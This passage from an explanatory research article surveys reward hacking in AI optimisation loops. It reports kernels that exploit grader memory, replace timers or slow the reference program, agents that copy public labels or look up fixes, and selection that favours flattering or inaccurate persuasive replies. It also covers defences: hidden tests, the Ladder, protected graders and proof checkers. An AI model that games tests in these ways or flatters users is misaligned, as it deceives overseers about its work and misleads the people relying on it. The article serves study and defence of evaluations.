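The theory proves that a searcher can inflate the score, not that every search will, so Gallego goes too far in presenting it as a proof that gaming is "inevitable". The 33 honest transfers are evidence against inevitability. The theory also assumes that the evaluation settings are a random sample of the ones that matter, but in the experiments they left out whole cases, such as d = 3. A kernel can fail on a missing case no matter how little information the comparisons leak.

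A companion result is that a hidden setting is hard to game when it has many more likely values than a program can name. A few branches can cover a short public list, such as the standard parameters of an encryption scheme, but they will almost certainly miss a problem size drawn from 100,000 equally likely values. A wide range of possible values doesn't prevent grade D failures, because a method that suits evenly spread data doesn't need to name any value.

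*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found a similar pattern after adding hidden tests with different input data to another set of kernel tasks. Of the 453 fast kernels that passed these tests, the audit counted only four as genuine cheats. The cheats it found relied on things the new tests did not vary, such as the problem's dimensions.

### Fast kernels that don't speed up training

Gallego's hidden settings test a kernel on its own, but people usually want a fast kernel to speed up a larger program. Zhao and colleagues used the larger program's speedup as the hidden measure in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. This is the earlier study that found a growing gap between visible and real success over 100 steps.

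The study covered 43 kernel tasks, where the real goal was faster training of whole models, and ten contest problems that ask for the best schedule, packing or similar solution. On the contest problems, the search saw scores on a few test cases, while the hidden measure used the full set. Each search ran for 100 steps, three times per task. The researchers counted reward hacking whenever the visible result improved and the hidden one did not:

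| Model | Kernel tasks | Contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 43% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 71% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 33% |

These rates are for the plain search. The overall rates, which include the versions in which the model reviewed its own work, were 73.8 per cent for kernels and 46.8 per cent for contest problems. The models' rates on the contest problems are too uncertain to rank the models.

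Some of this was gaming in the ordinary sense. A kernel can run faster, for example, by skipping the gradient calculations that training needs. But the definition also counts harmless failures. If a kernel takes up 2 per cent of training time and the search makes it twice as fast, training takes only 1 per cent less time, and small variations in timing could hide the gain. That kernel could count as reward hacking even though it does what its user asked. Unlike Gallego, the researchers did not grade failures by cause. The 73.8 per cent is therefore the share of searches whose visible gain was no use in training, and the share that involved a trick could be much lower.

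They also tried having the model review its work at random moments instead of after every improvement. On the kernel tasks, a 15 per cent chance of review after each step lowered the rate from 78.5 to 61.5 per cent, but the rate was 81.6 per cent with a 10 per cent chance and 79.9 per cent with a 20 per cent chance. There is no obvious reason why 15 per cent should work when 10 and 20 do not, so this improvement may not be repeatable. On the contest problems, a 20 per cent chance of review raised the rate from 44.1 to 53.6 per cent.

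### A company's announcement and a live contest

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia's graphics processors. Sakana claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside analysts could not reproduce them. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company then admitted that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In some cases this let kernels avoid the correctness check.

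*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes one way a memory exploit can work. The scaffold first runs a trusted program to get the right answers, which can remain in the processor's memory afterwards. The candidate kernel then allocates memory for its own answers. If it gets the same memory, it can write nothing and still pass. A kernel that does no work is also very fast, so a search that selects for speed will keep it.

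Sakana's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), reported cheating kernels with false speedups of 50 to 120 times and introduced a stricter benchmark. Other researchers have since been careful with the company's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each problem they compared, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) started with the fastest kernel that had passed, had a model review it for gaming, and moved to the next fastest if it failed. This order makes sense because a false speedup is most likely to be at the top.

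Open contests have the same problem. *KernelBot* is a platform where people compete to write the fastest kernels, and its evaluation code is public. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues describe KernelGuard, a system they added to catch cheating in three live competitions for AMD processors in 2026. It combines fixed rules, a check for speeds that the hardware could not reach, and a language model that looks for new tricks. Before they added it, 4,889 of 141,800 submissions (3.45 per cent) were hacks, compared with 152 of 40,998 (0.37 per cent) afterwards.

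The drop is large, but this is only a before-and-after comparison, and neither figure counts tricks that nobody recognized. The contestants may also have changed over the 32 days. The rates combine people and coding agents, so they don't show how often agents cheat. In *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), where the submissions came from agents, the checks rejected 14.5 per cent. The most common trick was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required. Other submissions replaced the function that measures time or hid work where the timer didn't measure it.

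Hacked kernels can spoil selection by speed even if they make up only 3.45 per cent of the total. If all 4,889 of them appear faster than every legitimate kernel, they fill the top places in the ranking.

### Selection or a good guess?

The experiment doesn't establish Gallego's conclusion that "selection pressure alone" produced the gaming, because the models also had detailed information about the test. Their prompts described how the scaffold calculated the score, and the feedback listed each measured setting by name. GPT-5.5 wrote that "the benchmark sizes are already known" when explaining one of its special branches. A competent programmer or a myopic model might tune for those sizes if given the same instructions.

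For other failures, selection is the better explanation. In the special multiplication task, Opus 4.7 never mentioned the hidden kind of setting in ten rounds of reasoning, so it probably did not sacrifice that setting on purpose. The same model wrote a magnetism simulation that ran slightly slower than the original on two of the three measured sizes, but the loop kept it because a large gain on the smallest size raised the average.

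Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) gives an even clearer example of an accidental high score. The company's agent wrote a kernel that asked for 256 bytes more memory than the processor allowed. The kernel returned garbage almost at once, so it appeared to be 104 times as fast as the standard version. It passed because the check allowed errors of up to 0.001, while the right answers were around 0.00006. A loop that keeps the fastest passing kernel would have kept this one, even though the model had not guessed anything about the test.

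Either explanation is consistent with the numbers. Fifteen of Gallego's 53 winning kernels, or 28 per cent, had grade A, B or C. If each winner was the best of ten independent attempts, selection could have made such kernels at most ten times as common among the winners as among all attempts, so the models would have had to write them in at least 2.8 per cent of attempts. But Gallego's attempts were not independent, and feedback may have raised the rate from round to round.

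The code around the model also seems to matter. During the search by Srikanth and colleagues, the agents' rate of reward hacking on separate kernel tasks fell from 55 to 32 per cent, although the search never selected for this. The researchers tested only 38 cases per agent, so the fall could be partly chance, and they can't say which rewrites of the code caused it. One rewrite told the model that a hidden test would judge its solutions, which could change both the model's guess about the benchmark and what the loop selected.

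To separate the two causes, an experiment would have to vary them independently. In half the runs, the model would see the names and values of the measured settings, as in Gallego's study. In the other half, it would see only an overall score. Within each half, some runs would keep the faster kernel, and others would choose at random which correct kernel to keep. The researchers would then test every proposal, including the discarded ones, on hidden settings.

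The model's guess would be enough to explain special branches if they were just as common when chance decided which kernels survived, but if they became common only when speed decided, selection would be a large part of the cause. Runs without named settings would show whether this happens even when the model has little to guess from. The settings would need unusual values, since GPT-5.5 guessed a standard one without help. Each version of the experiment would also need many runs, because distinguishing a rate of 28 per cent from one of 14 per cent takes about 130 final kernels per version, more than twice Gallego's total number of wins.

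A first step using existing data would take much less work, because Gallego released every candidate kernel. The first proposal in each of the 65 runs came before the loop had selected anything, so counting the special branches in those 65 kernels would estimate how often the models write them without selection.

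## When a person's reaction is the test

A chatbot user who keeps pressing "regenerate" until she likes the answer is running a retry loop by hand. She decides when to stop based on her own impression of the answer. Unlike with an automated search, there is no script anyone can read to find out what the loop selects for.

Let P(y) be the chance that the model gives answer y on one call, and a(y) the chance that she accepts it. If her standard stays the same, she ends up with y with probability

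P(y)·a(y) / A

where A is the chance that she accepts the answer to a single call. For a unit test, a(y) is normally 0 or 1. For a person it can be anything in between, and whatever makes an answer more welcome raises it.

Suppose she asks about a business plan that has a serious flaw. With invented numbers:

| Answer | Share of single answers | Chance that she accepts it | Share of answers she keeps |
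|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the flaw | 60% | 10% | 23% |
| Mentions it among compliments | 30% | 40% | 46% |
| Only praises the plan | 10% | 80% | 31% |

She needs about four attempts on average, and empty praise becomes three times as common. In practice, her standard may shift as she retries. A tired user accepts more answers, which weakens the selection. A user who has read three answers may also notice what the first one left out.

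Rephrasing turns this into a feedback loop. The corrections range from very informative to almost uninformative. In examples from *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), one student told ChatGPT to cut an essay by about 300 words, and another wanted code "without using boolean". A user quoted in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) asked for prompts for designing a phone wallpaper, then sent the same request again with the word "Best" added, which showed that the first answer had failed but not what was wrong with it.

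### What wins a person's approval

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) uses about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, to estimate what people reward. A language model scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. Between answers alike in other respects, a typical user would choose one scored 7 over one scored 3 in 73 per cent of cases, and would almost never choose one scored 0. But the user would choose an answer scored 10 over one scored 7 in only 57 per cent of cases.

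An answer one standard deviation longer than another would win 60 per cent of the time. Together, these estimates imply that a longer answer scored 7 would beat a perfect answer of ordinary length about 52 per cent of the time. Tentative wording lowered an answer's chance of winning only from 50 to about 47.5 per cent. Errors by the scoring model probably make people look less sensitive to accuracy than they are. Even so, these voters seem to reject large errors reliably and small ones only slightly more often than chance.

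People can also choose a better-presented report over a more accurate one. In *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), users submitted their own data and chose between two complete analyses, whose reports averaged 13 pages. Three AI judges voted on 500 of the same pairs. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5 per cent of these pairs, while the judges chose it in 68 to 78 per cent. The comparison favours the judges, because they had decided which report was more correct. With only 37 pairs, the users' figure is consistent with random choice, but even random choice would give no protection against the less correct report.

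A person's verdict can even depend on how the text appears on the screen. When a question was repeated, the French government's chatbot arena, compar:IA, chose at random between a stored answer, which appeared all at once, and a new one, which appeared gradually as the model wrote it. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared 265 texts that visitors had seen both ways. The texts won 57 per cent of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29 per cent when they appeared all at once. Voters also called them incorrect more often when they appeared all at once.

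### Pressing an agent for a higher score

Some users never look at the work and react only to a number. Chen, Lau and colleagues (*Chasing the Public Score*, 2026) studied what happens when such a user keeps asking a coding agent for a better score. They adapted 34 machine-learning tasks from Kaggle, a website that hosts prediction contests. In each task, the agent had to improve a program that made predictions from tables, text or images. The project folder held training data and a public evaluation set with the right answers (labels). A private evaluation set stayed hidden.

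After each round, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one, for up to 30 rounds. The researchers ran 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and DeepSeek families three times on each task, for a total of 1,326 runs. They counted a run as exploitative if the agent used the public labels as a shortcut in at least one round. GPT-5 mini screened every round, and GPT-5.4 inspected the rounds that GPT-5 mini flagged. In a check on 214 rounds, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 197. In 15 of the 17 disagreements, GPT-5.4 had missed an exploit, so the counts are probably too low.

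The researchers found 403 exploitative runs, at least one on every task. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but the rates it reports for each family fit 403.) GPT models exploited the labels in 61 per cent of runs and Claude models in 27 per cent, while Llama and DeepSeek models rarely did. GPT models mostly copied the labels straight into their predictions, and Claude models more often trained on them. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 had to locate characters in old Japanese documents. It turned the public labels into predictions and scored a perfect 1.00 on the public set and 0.00 on the private one.

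Among the runs that exploited the labels, the median first exploit came in round 7 for GPT and round 10 for Claude. A five-round test would have missed at least half of these cases. Models that did better on the private data also tended to exploit more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds.

To test the effect of pressure, the researchers changed the user's tone on three tasks with four of the models:

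| User's tone | Example | Runs with an exploit by round 5 | Average round of first exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | "Please try another clean improvement." | 25% | 19.7 |
| Firm | "Beat the current best." | 58% | 8.2 |
| Insistent | "Push harder and beat the current best now!!!" | 75% | 4.1 |
| Hostile | Insults and swearing | 42% | 12.2 |

If the chance of a first exploit was constant over the first five rounds, the insistent tone raised it from about 6 to 24 per cent per round. Each row covers only 12 runs. The difference between mild and insistent is probably real, but the lower figure for hostile messages could be due to chance. The mild user also got exploits by continuing to ask.

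An explicit ban on using the public labels for training, tuning or prediction reduced exploitative runs from 12 of 12 to 1 of 12. A softer reminder to treat the labels as part of a held-out test reduced them only to 9 of 12. After reading the reminder, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the labels in the Japanese task, but then copied them into its predictions.

The pressure worked mainly by changing what the agent wrote next, since the simulated user didn't choose among finished programs. It also made it hard for an honest agent to stop, because the user made another demand after every score short of perfect. In many GPT runs, the agent copied the labels, reached a perfect score and stopped soon afterwards.

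### Replies chosen to change a mind

In a study of political persuasion, selection acted on the replies themselves. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. A language model tried to persuade participants of a particular position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no such conversation.

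The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would move the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies in the second experiment and 20 in the third. The participant saw only the one the trained GPT-4o rated most persuasive.

In the second experiment, this selection raised the persuasion of two open Llama models by 2.32 points on average. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Selection also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points across the two models. Another AI model with web search checked the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

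Selection had less effect on commercial models. It made no measurable difference in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies vary less, which would leave the scorer with less to choose from.

The loss of accuracy seems to have been a by-product. Persuasive conversations tended to contain more factual claims, and selection added about one claim per conversation in the Llama models. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. So the scorer probably gave higher scores to replies with many claims, and some of the extra claims were false.

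The researchers told the persuading model to persuade whether or not the scorer was in use, so this isn't an example of a model with innocent aims. But when they added the scorer to the commercial models or the basic Llama models, they didn't change the models or their instructions. Each call still produced one reply to the latest message, and the scorer chose among these replies by their predicted effect on the listener's opinion, which the researchers measured only after the conversation ended. A model whose goals didn't extend beyond its current reply could supply the candidates just as well.

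Selection also compounds when it is repeated at every turn. Conversations lasted seven turns on average. With 12 candidates per turn, and for a given set of messages from the participant, a particular sequence of seven replies could become up to 12⁷, or about 36 million, times as likely as without the scorer. This is an upper limit, and the practical effect can be much smaller, as the measured gain of two or three points shows.

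### From one user to millions

A user who regenerates an answer selects for her own taste. Fradkin and colleagues simulated this by drawing ten answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and choosing one using their estimates of what people like. They estimated that an answer chosen for the average user's taste would beat a single draw 56 per cent of the time, and one chosen for the particular user's taste would do so 61 per cent of the time. No new people voted on these answers, so the figures depend on the estimates. Still, they suggest that retrying can get a user an answer that suits her better than one a company selects for everyone.

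A company, however, can detect much smaller preferences. Suppose people approve of a plain answer 50 per cent of the time and a slightly flattering one 51 per cent. No user could notice this difference in her own ratings. With a million ratings of each kind of answer, the gap is about 14 times its standard error, so an automatic process would choose the flattering kind almost every time. If the company then trains the model on the ratings, people who never rated anything also get more flattering answers.

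Chai Research, whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, used individual retries for this kind of selection. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes how the company trained scorers on what users did after each reply. One kind of label marked a reply as bad if the user pressed the regenerate button, and another if the user left soon afterwards. The chatbot then wrote several replies to each message and sent the one with the highest score. Scorers that set a new record for conversation length went on to a 30-day test with at least 10,000 new users in each group.

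The method lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent and raised retention, the share of users who came back, by more than 30 per cent. As in the 30-day email example, the model wrote one message at a time while the company selected for an effect that appeared weeks later. Retention doesn't show whether a user enjoys the conversations or has come to depend on them.

Developers can also use people's reactions directly in training. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.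 Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

People's reactions had also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That would catch flattery that people later tire of. But it would also lengthen the selection's horizon, and Chai's retention figures show that a long-run measure can reward attachment as easily as quality.

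Evidence from Anthropic's Claude suggests that such feedback is risky but that selection doesn't always amplify the risk. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average when they could distort a user's beliefs or when the user handed over moral judgments or personal decisions to the model. The researchers then drew 32 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to each of 360 prompts designed to invite such behaviour, and selected among them with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Stronger selection didn't much change how often the chosen answers showed this behaviour, so this reward model didn't simply reproduce the preference in the raw ratings, nor did it correct for it.

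### Where each check is weaker

People also reject bad work that a fixed test would pass. A programmer who reads the leap-year function will spot the exception for 1900 at once, even though the function passes all five tests. Project maintainers turn down patches for faults that no test covers. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem that the company's automated tests had missed. On Arena, visitors rejected both answers in 15 per cent of comparisons, whereas ordinary best-of-n has to pick one.

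This is a good reply to the claim that a test suite must be safer than a person, but it holds only if the person looks at the work. In *Chasing the Public Score*, a user who opened the program would often have seen that it copied the labels. The simulated user read only the score, so it pressured the model without judging its work.

A person is a better check than a fixed test when a fault is easy to see but nobody thought to test for it, and a worse one when the fault doesn't show in the answer, as with an invented statistic or a bug in a rare case. Better information can help the person judge. In an experiment in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people saw the relevant background along with each pair of answers. When they preferred one answer, their choice matched a language model's ranking of correctness in 41 of 57 cases (72 per cent).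 They rated the answers equally good in another 39 cases.

A person's check can also be worse than no check at all. If she likes a fault, she may accept wrong answers more often than right ones, and t/f, the ratio of the acceptance rate for right answers to the rate for wrong ones, then falls below 1. A test that overlooks a fault has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged. The woman with the business plan accepts frank criticism 10 per cent of the time and empty praise 80 per cent, a ratio of one to eight. A single call is six times as likely to give her criticism as praise, but after her retries she is more likely to end up with praise. Fixed tests can also have ratios below 1 when cheating helps a program pass, as it did for the compiler that looked up its answers in a table.

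Waiting for the consequences improves a person's judgment only if she recognizes them. Sharma and colleagues found that ratings were below average in conversations where users had acted on the model's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret. Some had sent messages the model wrote for them and then felt the words weren't their own. But ratings were above average where users had come to believe something false, apparently because they hadn't noticed it was false.

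An agent's report on its own work can hide a fault even from a careful reader. In Zhang's study, a coding agent deleted a test, and its message would have satisfied anyone who read nothing else. A script that counted the tests before and after the agent's work would have caught the deletion.

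## Stronger checks: hidden tests, protected graders and proof checkers

A programmer who doubts her visible tests can hold some back and run them only on the loop's final output. If the output fails, she will be tempted to let the loop continue until something passes both sets, but that makes the held-out tests part of the check. If she does this with a held-out test for the year 2100, the loop can no longer return a leap-year function that fails on 2100, but it can return one with special cases for both 1900 and 2100, and she has no test left to reveal the problem.

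The more a hidden test reveals, the faster it loses its value. A blind retry loop only gets more chances to pass by luck, but a search that uses a score from every attempt can undermine the test much more.

### Rationing what a hidden test reveals

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on prediction contests like those on Kaggle. Contestants guess thousands of yes-or-no labels and see a score based on some of them. Someone who knows nothing about the problem can submit random guesses, keep the submissions that scored above 50 per cent, and take a majority vote among them for each label. The vote combines the small advantage that each kept submission has on the scored labels. With 4,000 scored labels and 1,000 random submissions, the vote should be right on about 61 per cent of the scored labels but only 50 per cent of any others.

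The Ladder is a way of reporting scores that resists this attack:

```
best = no score yet
for each submission:
    if score(submission) beats best by more than the margin:
        best = score(submission), rounded
    report best
```

Under the Ladder, a contestant whose submission doesn't clearly beat their previous best sees only the old score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.05, the reported score can change only about 20 times, however many submissions they make. In Gallego's analysis of program search, 10,000 comparisons would leak 10,000 bits. With the Ladder, a list of the few reports that changed the score is enough to reconstruct all 10,000, and that list takes at most about 430 bits. The worst-case error therefore grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of submissions, rather than with the square root of that number as on an ordinary leaderboard.

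Even so, an organizer using this margin would need about 60,000 hidden cases to be 95 per cent sure that the reported best score is within 0.1 of the truth after 10,000 submissions. The tasks in *SpecBench* have about 90 held-out tests each. The Ladder also hides real improvements smaller than the margin.

Blum and Hardt also designed a version that sets its own margin by testing whether an improvement is statistically significant. In a simulated attack with 4,000 scored labels, it kept the error small, while the ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate. When they replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest, the rankings hardly changed, and the original leaderboard had shown little overfitting. Reusing a hidden test is therefore not always harmful, but the 200 teams in that contest had submitted about nine times each, far less often than an automated search might.

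Running many searches at once weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden cases the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. A company would have the same problem if it ran 50 agents against the same hidden tests and kept a separate best score for each agent.

A hidden test can give a misleading score even when nobody is attacking it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 hidden ones. Each example has 10,000 variables, all random numbers, and a label chosen by coin flip. The analyst kept only the variables whose link to the label had the same direction in both sets, then picked the 500 with the strongest link in training. The resulting classifier scored over 63 per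 cent on both sets, although nothing can predict a coin flip more than half the time.

Their remedy, the reusable holdout, answers the analyst's questions through a program called Thresholdout, which compares the result on the training examples with the result on the hidden ones. If the two are close (within about 0.04 in the experiment), it returns the training result, so the analyst learns only that they agree. Otherwise, it returns the hidden result with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the simulation, this prevented the false 63 per cent. When the researchers made 20 of the variables informative, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

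Thresholdout can answer a very large number of questions if few of them reveal overfitting. A loop whose candidates keep passing the visible tests but failing the hidden ones would soon exhaust the budget for such questions. Like Gallego's bound, the Ladder and Thresholdout assume that the hidden cases are a random sample of the cases that matter.

### Keeping the agent away from the grader

Rationing is useless if an agent can rewrite the program that calculates the score. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, gave agents three machine-learning tasks and tested two protections. One calculates the score with an untouched copy of the evaluation code, and the other blocks access to the test data during training. A scripted attacker tried both kinds of cheating, 120 times per model under each arrangement, and got the same result every time:

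| Protection | Rewriting the evaluation code | Training on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Untouched copy of the code | Blocked | Succeeds |
| No access to test data | Succeeds | Blocked |
| Both | Blocked | Blocked |

Agents that were not told to cheat tampered with the evaluation code in half their runs, and the logs contain no record of them opening the test data. Scoring with an untouched copy of that code necessarily reduced successful tampering to zero, because the agents' edits no longer affected the score.

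The figure of one half is weak evidence about current agents. Atinafu and Cohen used TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, both small and old. The rate was also exactly 0.5 with each model, and the runs were split evenly between two agent designs, so one design may have always edited the evaluation code and the other never, though the paper doesn't break the figure down. The logs could also miss files that an agent read through a separate process.

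The copy of the evaluation code raised the typical running time by 25 to 31 per cent. The two protections together added only about 2 per cent when the agent made no edits.

Agents can also find answers outside the grader, such as official fixes in a project's history or on the web. At Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, compared an ordinary test harness with a strict one. The strict harness removes the project's history until scoring and blocks network access except to approved package registries:

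| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Cursor has an interest in these results because it competes with the other companies and offers its own benchmark as an alternative. But Cursor's own model, Composer, had the largest drop.

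An AI auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63 per cent of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro. Those runs account for about 55 points of its score, but the strict harness lowered the score by 14 points. So Opus could apparently have fixed most of those bugs without looking up the answer. Some of the 14 points lost may also have come from legitimate work that needed the web. Jain adds that attempts to cheat became more common when the prompt told the model to work without stopping, an instruction similar to the one in the official Ralph plugin.

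Stricter tests take away tools that programmers normally use. Jain recommends removing history and web access only from tests where they reveal the answer.

### Finding and repairing faulty tests

Even with the grader locked, the tests may be weak. *BenchShield* (2026) points out that a run can respect every boundary and still exploit a weak criterion for success. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is by telling three leading models to pass tests without doing the work. The models couldn't see the tests, but they succeeded on 323 of 1,968 tasks, or 16 per cent. One task was to set up a virtual display with three screen sizes. An agent replaced the program that lists the sizes with a script that printed the expected text.

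The researchers then automated the repairs. A "hacker" model looks for an exploit, a "fixer" changes the tests to block it, and a "solver" attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps the change only if the solver still passes. Then the hacker tries again, for up to ten rounds. During repair the hacker can read the tests, which makes up for some of its weakness compared with later attackers. On a task about fast kernels, it found that it could slow down the reference program instead of speeding up its own, which produced an apparent speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts by hackers that couldn't read the tests found this trick.

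The cheaper Gemini 3 Flash did the repairs, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then attacked the repaired tests without seeing them:

| Successful attacks | KernelBench, before and after | Terminal Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker told of a known exploit | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Attacker given no hints | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |

The KernelBench tasks all use the same grader, so a repair for one protects the others. The 77 Terminal Bench tasks each have their own tests, which probably explains why many exploits of those tasks survived. To save money on KernelBench, the researchers replaced the solver with a single known solution, so they didn't notice at first that the fixer had blocked a legitimate way of compiling code.

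Overly strict tests like that are a problem because a loop continues until something passes. In the earlier example, the model was right on 10 per cent of its attempts, the tests accepted 2 per cent of wrong answers, and 85 per cent of accepted answers were right. If the tests also rejected nine out of ten right answers, that share would fall to 36 per cent, and if they rejected every right answer, all accepted answers would be wrong. In a feedback loop, false failure messages can also make the programs worse, as the experiment with swapped test outputs showed.

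Overly strict tests are common even in carefully screened benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent, mostly tests that rejected correct work. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that didn't appear in the task description. OpenAI audited only these 138 tasks, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks out of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among those it didn't cover.

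Such tests favour models that were trained on the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning included the fact that the project had added this parameter in a later version. OpenAI found signs that the training data of all the leading models it tested included some of the benchmark's solutions.

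OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation after auditing the new benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict and others too lax. Human reviewers chose lax tests as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, while an AI pipeline supervised by a researcher did so in 4.1 per cent.

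Models can write better tests, but those tests need checking too. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write wrong patches for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. On 14 of them, at least one wrong patch passed the task's tests. Rajan then tried to repair 11 weak tasks with model-written tests. A judge model approved the repairs on ten, but many of the new tests were wrong. One expected a function to decode special characters when its purpose was to encode them. When Rajan ran the new tests on the official solutions, 65 of 105 (61.9 per cent) failed.

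Rajan's improved procedure replaces any test that the official solution fails. According to the judge, it repaired nine of the 11 tasks. But the judge only predicted that the new tests would catch the wrong patches, and nobody ran the tests on those patches as part of the procedure. The procedure also requires a correct solution, which a benchmark has but a programmer using a loop to find one usually doesn't.

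### Proof checkers

A proof checker comes closest to having no false acceptances. In Lean, the best-known example, a user states a theorem in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proposed proof. Subramanian (2026) explains in *Lean* that only the kernel has to be trustworthy, whatever the source of the proof. Suppose that a model finds a valid proof once in a million attempts and that the kernel accepts one invalid proof in a billion. Then 99.9 per cent of accepted proofs are valid. At the same success rate, unit tests that accepted 2 per cent of wrong answers would accept about 20,000 wrong answers for every correct one.

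An exact check also makes feedback safer. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, searched for small logic programs with eight yes-or-no inputs, using a checker that tried all 256 combinations. Blind search needed 1,094 checks on average. When the checker returned one failing input after each wrong candidate, the search could skip other candidates that would fail on that input, and it needed about ten checks. Lu proved that both searches return the same program. A program that merely special-cases the failing inputs can't pass, because the checker also tests every other input.

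Mathematicians can therefore use proofs that nobody has time to read closely. Anthropic's complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. In June 2026, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI used a new model to produce a complete formal proof of the Erdős counterexample. A mathematician quoted on the link blog skybrian-links.exe.xyz called the code "sometimes horrible, although sometimes decent", but found that it contained a proof.

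The main drawback is that somebody has to state the goal exactly. This is possible for a theorem and for some programs, but not for a goal like writing an honest email, which has no formal definition.

### Misstated theorems and faulty checkers

A valid proof can leave out something the user cares about. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI that converted the compression library zlib to Lean, passed its test suite and proved this theorem for any data under one gigabyte:

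decompress(compress(data)) = data

Two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, although they compress nothing. Only the test suite rules them out. The theorem also covers only files that the matching compressor produced. kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers* reports two faults that the valid proof didn't cover, both found when a testing tool fed the library malformed files. The code that reads archives used the size stated in a file without checking it, so a crafted file could stop the program from working. A 156-byte file could also make Lean's supporting code write past the end of a block of memory.

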